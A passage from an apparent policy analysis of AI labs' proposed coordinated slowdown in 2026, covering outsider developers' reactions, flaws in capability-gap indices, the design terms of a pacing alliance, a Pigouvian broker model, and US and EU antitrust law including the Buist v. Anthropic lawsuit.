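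Chinese researchers' objections are the most direct evidence of how outsiders saw the proposal. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people still building their careers can't withstand a pause the way those who already have resources can. Lin Junyang, formerly a lead researcher on Qwen, complained of being told to slow down just as Chinese developers were trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the Americans always had the right to set the rules and change them. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

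These people were speaking for themselves, and none of them sets a company's budget. Their statements show that the call persuaded few of them to slow down, but not that it made anyone speed up. Exame dates Zhang's post to Friday 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, so he must have been answering an argument that was already going around. That makes 12 September a less reliable starting date than it looks. But investors seem to have been surprised. 郑 reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.36 per cent the following Monday and regained the loss within three days.

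In the essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace, but he also asked Washington to tighten chip restrictions and stop the copying of American models. He predicted that these two measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese company that rushed to rent chips in October might have been taking advantage of American restraint, or it might have been stocking up before the rules changed. Comparing dates cannot show which, because Amodei made both requests on the same day.

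### Meta and the smaller American outsiders

Meta said it would continue under its own rules and slow down when its own safety work required it. If that is accurate, its best response hardly depends on what the other developers do.

Meta was still competing in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places it, with OpenAI and Google, between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one. Meta could be in that position whether it had sped up, slowed down a little or kept to its plans. The best available test would be to compare its spending plans for 2027 with whatever it had told investors before 12 September, though an increase might instead reflect demand for its products.

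Smaller American developers are outsiders too, and reporters have paid them much less attention. In late November, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a model that people can download and run themselves. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as an Alibaba model that had been out for several months. Counting only Chinese releases would leave out this competition.

### The November reports

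In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The model was to have about 3 trillion parameters. One person blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said that new chip rules could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. A count of releases would include one model for November but would not show the delay.

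Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and expected the six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. It was trying to rent computers in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. One of Reuters' sources said it had also begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. If this account is right, Moonshot was working harder to get ahead while expecting that its next flagship could come later.

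A developer can increase its effort and still progress more slowly. Suppose it raises its effort by 10 per cent, while restrictions cut what it gets from each unit of effort by 20 per cent. Its progress falls by 12 per cent. An observer with only a capability index would wrongly conclude that the developer had reduced its effort.

The indices also differ from one another. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates for May and June. The Russian business magazine Инк gives Bloomberg's later figure and an assessment by the American standards agency NIST. The table adds the estimates that Tom's Hardware collected.

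| When | What was compared | Chinese models' gap |
|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models (NIST) | About 8 months |
| May | Best models on benchmarks (Bloomberg Intelligence) | 9% |
| June | The same | 6% |
| September | The same | About 3% |
| September | Downloadable models and the frontier (Mozilla) | 3 to 6 months |
| Autumn | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch) | 6 to 7 months |
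| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis) | 47 points against 65 |

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3 per cent gap between US and Chinese AI the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That figure is a projection, so it isn't evidence that the gap had already grown.

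A percentage gap can shrink even when the follower gains no time. Suppose the leader's score on a test rises from 50 to 70, 85, 93 and 97 at six-month intervals, and a follower reaches each score exactly six months later. The follower's score is at first 29 per cent below the leader's, then 18, 9 and 4 per cent below. The follower is still six months behind, but the percentage gap shrinks because the leader's gains get smaller as its score nears the test's maximum.

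The opposite mistake is possible with the Artificial Analysis index. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 53 against 63 for Claude Opus 5, a gap of 16 per cent. In November, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 was 28 per cent. Some of that increase arose because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

The gap looks fairly steady when measured in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months, close to Epoch's long-run average of seven. Qian similarly writes that evaluations had kept showing Chinese models behind over the past year, while people continued to describe them as catching up.

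Of the possible causes, defences against copying probably had more time to work by November than the chip rule did. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, ChinaTalk reports. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, and operators already serving Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Companies were nonetheless preparing for it. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

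### Ten weeks of evidence

The call became public on 12 September, 68 days before the chip rule took effect on 19 November. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation during that period, so even then the call's effect on outsiders can't be isolated. In 68 days, a company can bring a launch forward or sign a rental contract, but it can't plan, train and release a new flagship model.

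The autumn's records rule out a large, immediate slowdown by Chinese developers in response to the call. They kept releasing models and raising money, and they openly disagreed with the call. Releases had been rising since the spring and the funding rounds must have been under way beforehand, so neither shows that the call made developers speed up. It may still have had an effect, because the new restrictions could have hidden a modest increase in effort. None of these reports counts published safety work, so they can't show whether Chinese developers became more careful while they kept racing.

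If Moonshot keeps to its usual interval between flagship models, the next one, Kimi K4, would arrive around January 2027, but the person who spoke to Reuters expected it around the middle of that year. A launch close to January would suggest either that the restrictions hindered Moonshot less than its staff feared or that it made up for them with more effort. Its spending on computing power would help distinguish between these explanations.

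January is also when Anthropic decides whether to delay its training run further. If it does, outsiders will for the first time have an actual slowdown to respond to. The best way to prepare to measure their response is to record in December what each outsider has said it will spend and release in 2027.

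## Terms of an alliance that limit racing outside it

Anthropic can decide alone whether to extend its delay, but an alliance has to agree in advance on who may join, what members publish and when they may stop holding back. Each of these terms changes what an outsider gains by racing.

### Six terms and how they fail

Closed membership is the term most likely to make an alliance look like a threat. China Daily called the September proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Open membership reduces that threat and the risk of foreclosure, but not if the entry conditions keep firms out anyway, as SEMATECH's minimum dues did. Open membership can also make an alliance too large to change its own rules. If every member must agree to a change and each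 has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the change will pass 73 per cent of the time with three members but only 43 per cent of the time with eight.

When an alliance publishes safety results, the benefits spill over to firms outside it. An alliance can also lend computing power for safety work, which Felstead lists as a way to support smaller laboratories. Both can free an outsider's own resources for racing. If an outsider uses 10 of its 100 chips for safety tests and the alliance lends it 10 more, it can use all 100 of its own chips for training, 11 per cent more than before. Lending chips only for tests that the outsider wasn't already running would avoid this.

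An alliance that keeps safety work separate from capability work limits its own efficiency gain, so outsiders don't face stronger rivals. But the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a measure of how closely a safety result tracks a model's general capability. An alliance could fund only work that scores low on this measure, but researchers who depend on the money would learn to describe their projects to fit that rule.

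Verification lets outsiders see that the members' restraint is real, which matters if those outsiders would slow down in return. An auditor that reports only to members can't reassure anyone else. But an outsider that doesn't intend to slow down can learn from published reports how long it has to catch up.

A trigger allows members to end their restraint if their lead over an outsider falls to a set level. This maintains competitive pressure, because the outsider knows it can't easily overtake them. However, errors in measuring the lead can set off the trigger by mistake. Suppose the true lead is four months, the trigger is set at one month, and monthly estimates have a standard error of two months. If the errors are independent, there is a 56 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two low readings in a row cuts this to about 5 per cent, but delays the members' response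 to a real challenger by a month. They may not respond at all to a challenger that hides its best model.

Giving late joiners a share in the gains reduces what a firm loses by coming second, but it can also reward firms for waiting to join. Suppose an alliance lasts three years, restraint costs each member 4 a year, and every member receives 15 at the end. A firm that joins at the start nets 3, while one that joins for the last year nets 11. If members instead receive 5 for each year of membership, the early joiner still nets 3 and the late one nets 1.

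### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In the "assist clause" of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to separate agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

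For a third developer, this would resemble a merger between OpenAI and the leader. That developer would have one fewer rival, but the leader might gain OpenAI's researchers and chips. In the lottery contest, that would discourage the third developer only if the efficiency gain were large.

The charter doesn't specify who decides whether a project is value-aligned, how near to success counts as close, or what assistance includes. Felstead worries less that OpenAI might change its criteria than that it has no clear criteria to begin with. A close race is the most likely case, since the leading developers are usually only months apart, and it would be especially hard to judge. If a rival had a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI had 50 per cent, the rival would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably claim that it might still succeed first.

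Carrying out the clause could also be illegal. A company is allowed to stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The arrangement could then count as an agreement between competitors to produce less.

Felstead quoted the clause as a current commitment in November 2025, but it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules include an exception for careless competitors, which suggests it may not. Another developer would be unwise to rely on OpenAI to stand aside.

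### A broker that charges for added risk

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker to pair developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research findings. The broker charges them a fee equal to the extra risk their deal creates and spends the money on safety research. The scheme does not need a government to enforce it. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful activities by the amount of harm they do to other people.

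The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which two developers each decide when to release a system. If V is the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each developer if it isn't, I the cost of release and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second, then

- the first to release expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the second expects SπV − (1 − π)D.

Suppose V is 40, D is 20, I is 10 and S is 0.2.

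| Chance that the system is safe | First to release expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −6 |
| 83% | 13.3 | 3.3 |

When the chance of safety is 50 per cent, both developers expect to lose, but each would rather be first. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the Suicide Region. It runs from 33 to 50 at this chance of safety and disappears once the chance reaches 83 per cent. The developers still want to be first after that, but they no longer rush to release systems on which they expect to lose.

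Kapelko's fee for a deal is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here τ is the time spent on safety research before release, and λ is the rate at which that research makes the system safe. Sharing multiplies the value of two equal developers by k, and their values normally grow at rate μ. The first term is the risk added by each year of lost safety research, and the last is the number of years lost, which is the sum of the time each developer gains.

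Earlier in the race, two developers might each be worth 15. If sharing makes them 10 per cent more valuable, they gain 3 in total. With τ at two years, λ at 0.35 and μ at 0.3, the deal leaves eight months less for safety research and the fee is 2.3, so the developers keep 0.7. Kapelko's result depends on five assumptions, which can be tested with the same numbers.

Developers will use the broker only if direct deals cost more to arrange than the broker's fee. If the two developers could find a suitable exchange, write the contract and check on each other for 1.6, they would leave out the broker and pay nothing for safety. Kapelko argues that such costs are high, but Microsoft and OpenAI exchanged money, computing power and models on a very large scale without a broker.

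The fee must also be lower than the developers' gain from the deal. Kapelko expects large developers to meet this condition easily. But if a disaster would do 40 in damage instead of 20, the correct fee doubles to 4.6 and the developers refuse the deal. Their refusal avoids the added risk but leaves the safety fund empty. The fund would therefore receive the least when a disaster would do the most damage relative to the developers' value.

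Developers must stand to lose more in future business by going around the broker than they save. Going around it once saves each developer about 1.2, its half of the fee, while each deal made through the broker earns each about 0.34. With one deal a year and a 10 per cent chance each year that the race ends, future deals are worth 3.1, so developers do better by using the broker. If the chance is one in three, future deals are worth only 0.7, so a developer that expects the race to end soon has little reason to use the broker.

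The research that the fund pays for must make systems safer without making them more capable. Kapelko proves that if leakage into capabilities exceeds a critical level, no amount of extra business lets safety catch up. In a stricter version of the model, even slight leakage makes a very large fund counterproductive. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no agreed way to identify leak-free research and that some leakage may be unavoidable.

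Finally, the broker must start early, which in the example means while the developers' values are still well below 20. Extra money also brings diminishing returns, since doubling the flow of deals shortens the time needed by only about 29 per cent when safety research starts slowly. A sudden breakthrough, which the model doesn't rule out, could come too soon for the fund to work.

The fee doesn't account for how other developers respond. If a stronger pair led a third developer to release its own system four months earlier, nobody would have paid for that risk. National programmes might also bypass the broker. Kapelko replies that the American and Chinese governments already refuse to cooperate, so the broker would lose little without them. It may lose little in fees, but racing by national programmes would still add to the danger.

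### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits.

A pacing agreement could fall into either group. Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

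| How developers come to pause | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| They sign a contract with one another | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Each signs with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Still a risk, but there is an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires it | None |

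The wording of an agreement also matters. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

Antitrust law may prohibit such terms even if their purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a possible bar to weighing safety against lost competition. Courts are more lenient when a product couldn't exist without some agreement, as with the rules of a sports league. AI developers would find it hard to argue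 that this applies to them, because they can sell models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture. If the members notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research or the sale of products made outside the venture. It could protect three developers' work on a shared safety test, but not an agreement that each would delay its next model.

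### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and explicitly lists those that limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

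Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many joint research agreements in advance. If the members compete with one another, their combined market share generally can't exceed 25 per cent. All members must have full access to the final results, and the agreement can't stop them from doing their own research in unrelated fields. Leading AI developers might well exceed the market-share limit and would then have to justify their agreement individually.

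A pacing agreement would face much the same difficulty in Europe as in the United States. In the diesel case, the European Commission treated limits on technical development as a cartel, and it can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales.

### The September lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, the case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It asks for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

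Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

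ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies acting together. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The public record supports their complaint only in part, because it shows that the companies worked together and agreed with the aim, but not that any of them accepted a limit on speed. Under American law, similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement.

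SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural ruling didn't settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

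### The request for a waiver

Amodei's narrow request had become a broader one by October. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was unsympathetic, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

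The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered to meet any leading laboratory that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. One model is a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Similar guidance would suit laboratories sharing jailbreaks or incident reports, but the 2014 statement didn't cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

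No waiver had emerged by mid-November. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. Miller also thinks companies can do more joint safety work without a waiver than the debate over one suggests.

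However, guidance only shows companies what the government intends to do, and customers can still sue. A favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't have prevented the *Buist* case. Developers that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, and not only on shared tests, would probably need a new law.

### Do such agreements protect incumbents?

By "moat," Ferguson means whatever keeps new competitors away from the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request for an exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts warns that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

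The unsigned newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* applies this argument to the White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. The accord calls for each company to monitor its models, set up an internal verification team, use an outside auditor and assign a board committee to oversee the work. According to the newsletter, every signatory already does these things. If Congress made them compulsory, as the accord suggests it might, smaller developers would have to pay for systems that the leaders already had. For now, the accord is voluntary and has no deadlines or penalties, so it costs outsiders nothing.

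The concern about cost is legitimate. An audit system that costs $20 million a year would use 0.1 per cent of a $20 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Applying the rule only to very large training runs would spare most small developers, but a growing outsider would have to start paying for the system just as it began to threaten the leaders.

However, restraint alone is a poor way to protect incumbents. In most of the merger examples, outsiders gain when insiders hold back, and a developer that postpones its largest training run gives competitors time to catch up. To keep rivals out, the leaders would also need to burden them, either through a costly rule or by cutting off an input. Ferguson objected to that combination of regulation and exemption.

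Even a sincere agreement can shield its members from competition, so its terms are better evidence of whether it does than the members' motives. An alliance would give its members little protection if it let outsiders join, scaled its fees to their size and published its tests, but much more if it kept its tests private while asking Congress to make them compulsory.

### Three developers and two outsiders

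Suppose three equal developers agree to advance at half speed for at least a year, and Congress has made this legal. Two companies remain outside the agreement. Company X is American, buys its own chips and is four months behind. Company Y is foreign, is eight months behind, gets half of its progress from following the leaders, and has a government that sees AI as a source of military power.

| Term | Closed version | Open version |
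|---|---|---|
| Membership | The three founders only | Any developer that accepts inspection |
| Safety results | Private | Published, except for details that would help attackers |
| Joint work | Safety and training methods | Safety only |
| Verification | Members inspect one another | An independent auditor publishes how much computing power each member uses for training |
| Trigger for ending restraint | A "serious challenge", left undefined | An outsider comes within one month on fixed tests |
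| Late joiners | Get nothing | Get testing services for as long as they belong, worth $1.5 billion a year to X |

Suppose each month X gains on the members raises its sales by $1 billion a year, and full speed costs it $2 billion a year more than half speed. Under the closed version, X gains a month every two months at full speed. After a year it goes from four months behind to two months ahead, unless the members agree sooner on what a serious challenge is. Its sales are $6 billion higher and it is $4 billion better off after the extra cost, so it races.

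Under the open version, if X races, it comes within a month of the members after six months, and they return to full speed. X keeps a gain of three months, worth $3 billion a year, and is $1 billion better off after the cost of racing. Joining is worth more, at $1.5 billion, so X joins.

This prediction is sensitive to its assumptions. X would do better by racing if the members took more than a month to notice how close it was, or if each month gained was worth more than about $1.17 billion. The alliance therefore needs all three of the trigger, the auditor and the benefits of joining to keep X from racing.

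Company Y is harder to predict. Under either version, Y has less to learn from because the members slow down. If Y keeps its effort the same, it progresses at three quarters of its old speed, which still narrows the gap by three months in a year. Under the closed version, Y probably also sees the alliance as hostile, and its government pays for more original research. Under the open version, its government still refuses foreign inspectors but has less reason to pay for a larger programme.

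| Outsider and version | Prediction for the first year | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X, closed | Spends at least as much on training as it planned before the deal | It cuts training by more than 10 per cent although it has the money and chips |
| X, open | Joins within six months and keeps to half speed | It stays out, or joins and exceeds the limit |
| Y, closed | Spends at least 20 per cent more on its own research than planned | Its spending stays at or below the plan |
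| Y, open | Stays out, uses some of the published tests and spends within 10 per cent of its plan | It accepts inspectors, ignores the tests or raises spending by more than 10 per cent |

Both companies' spending plans must date from before the first rumour of the deal. New chip controls in the same year would make the test unreliable for Y.
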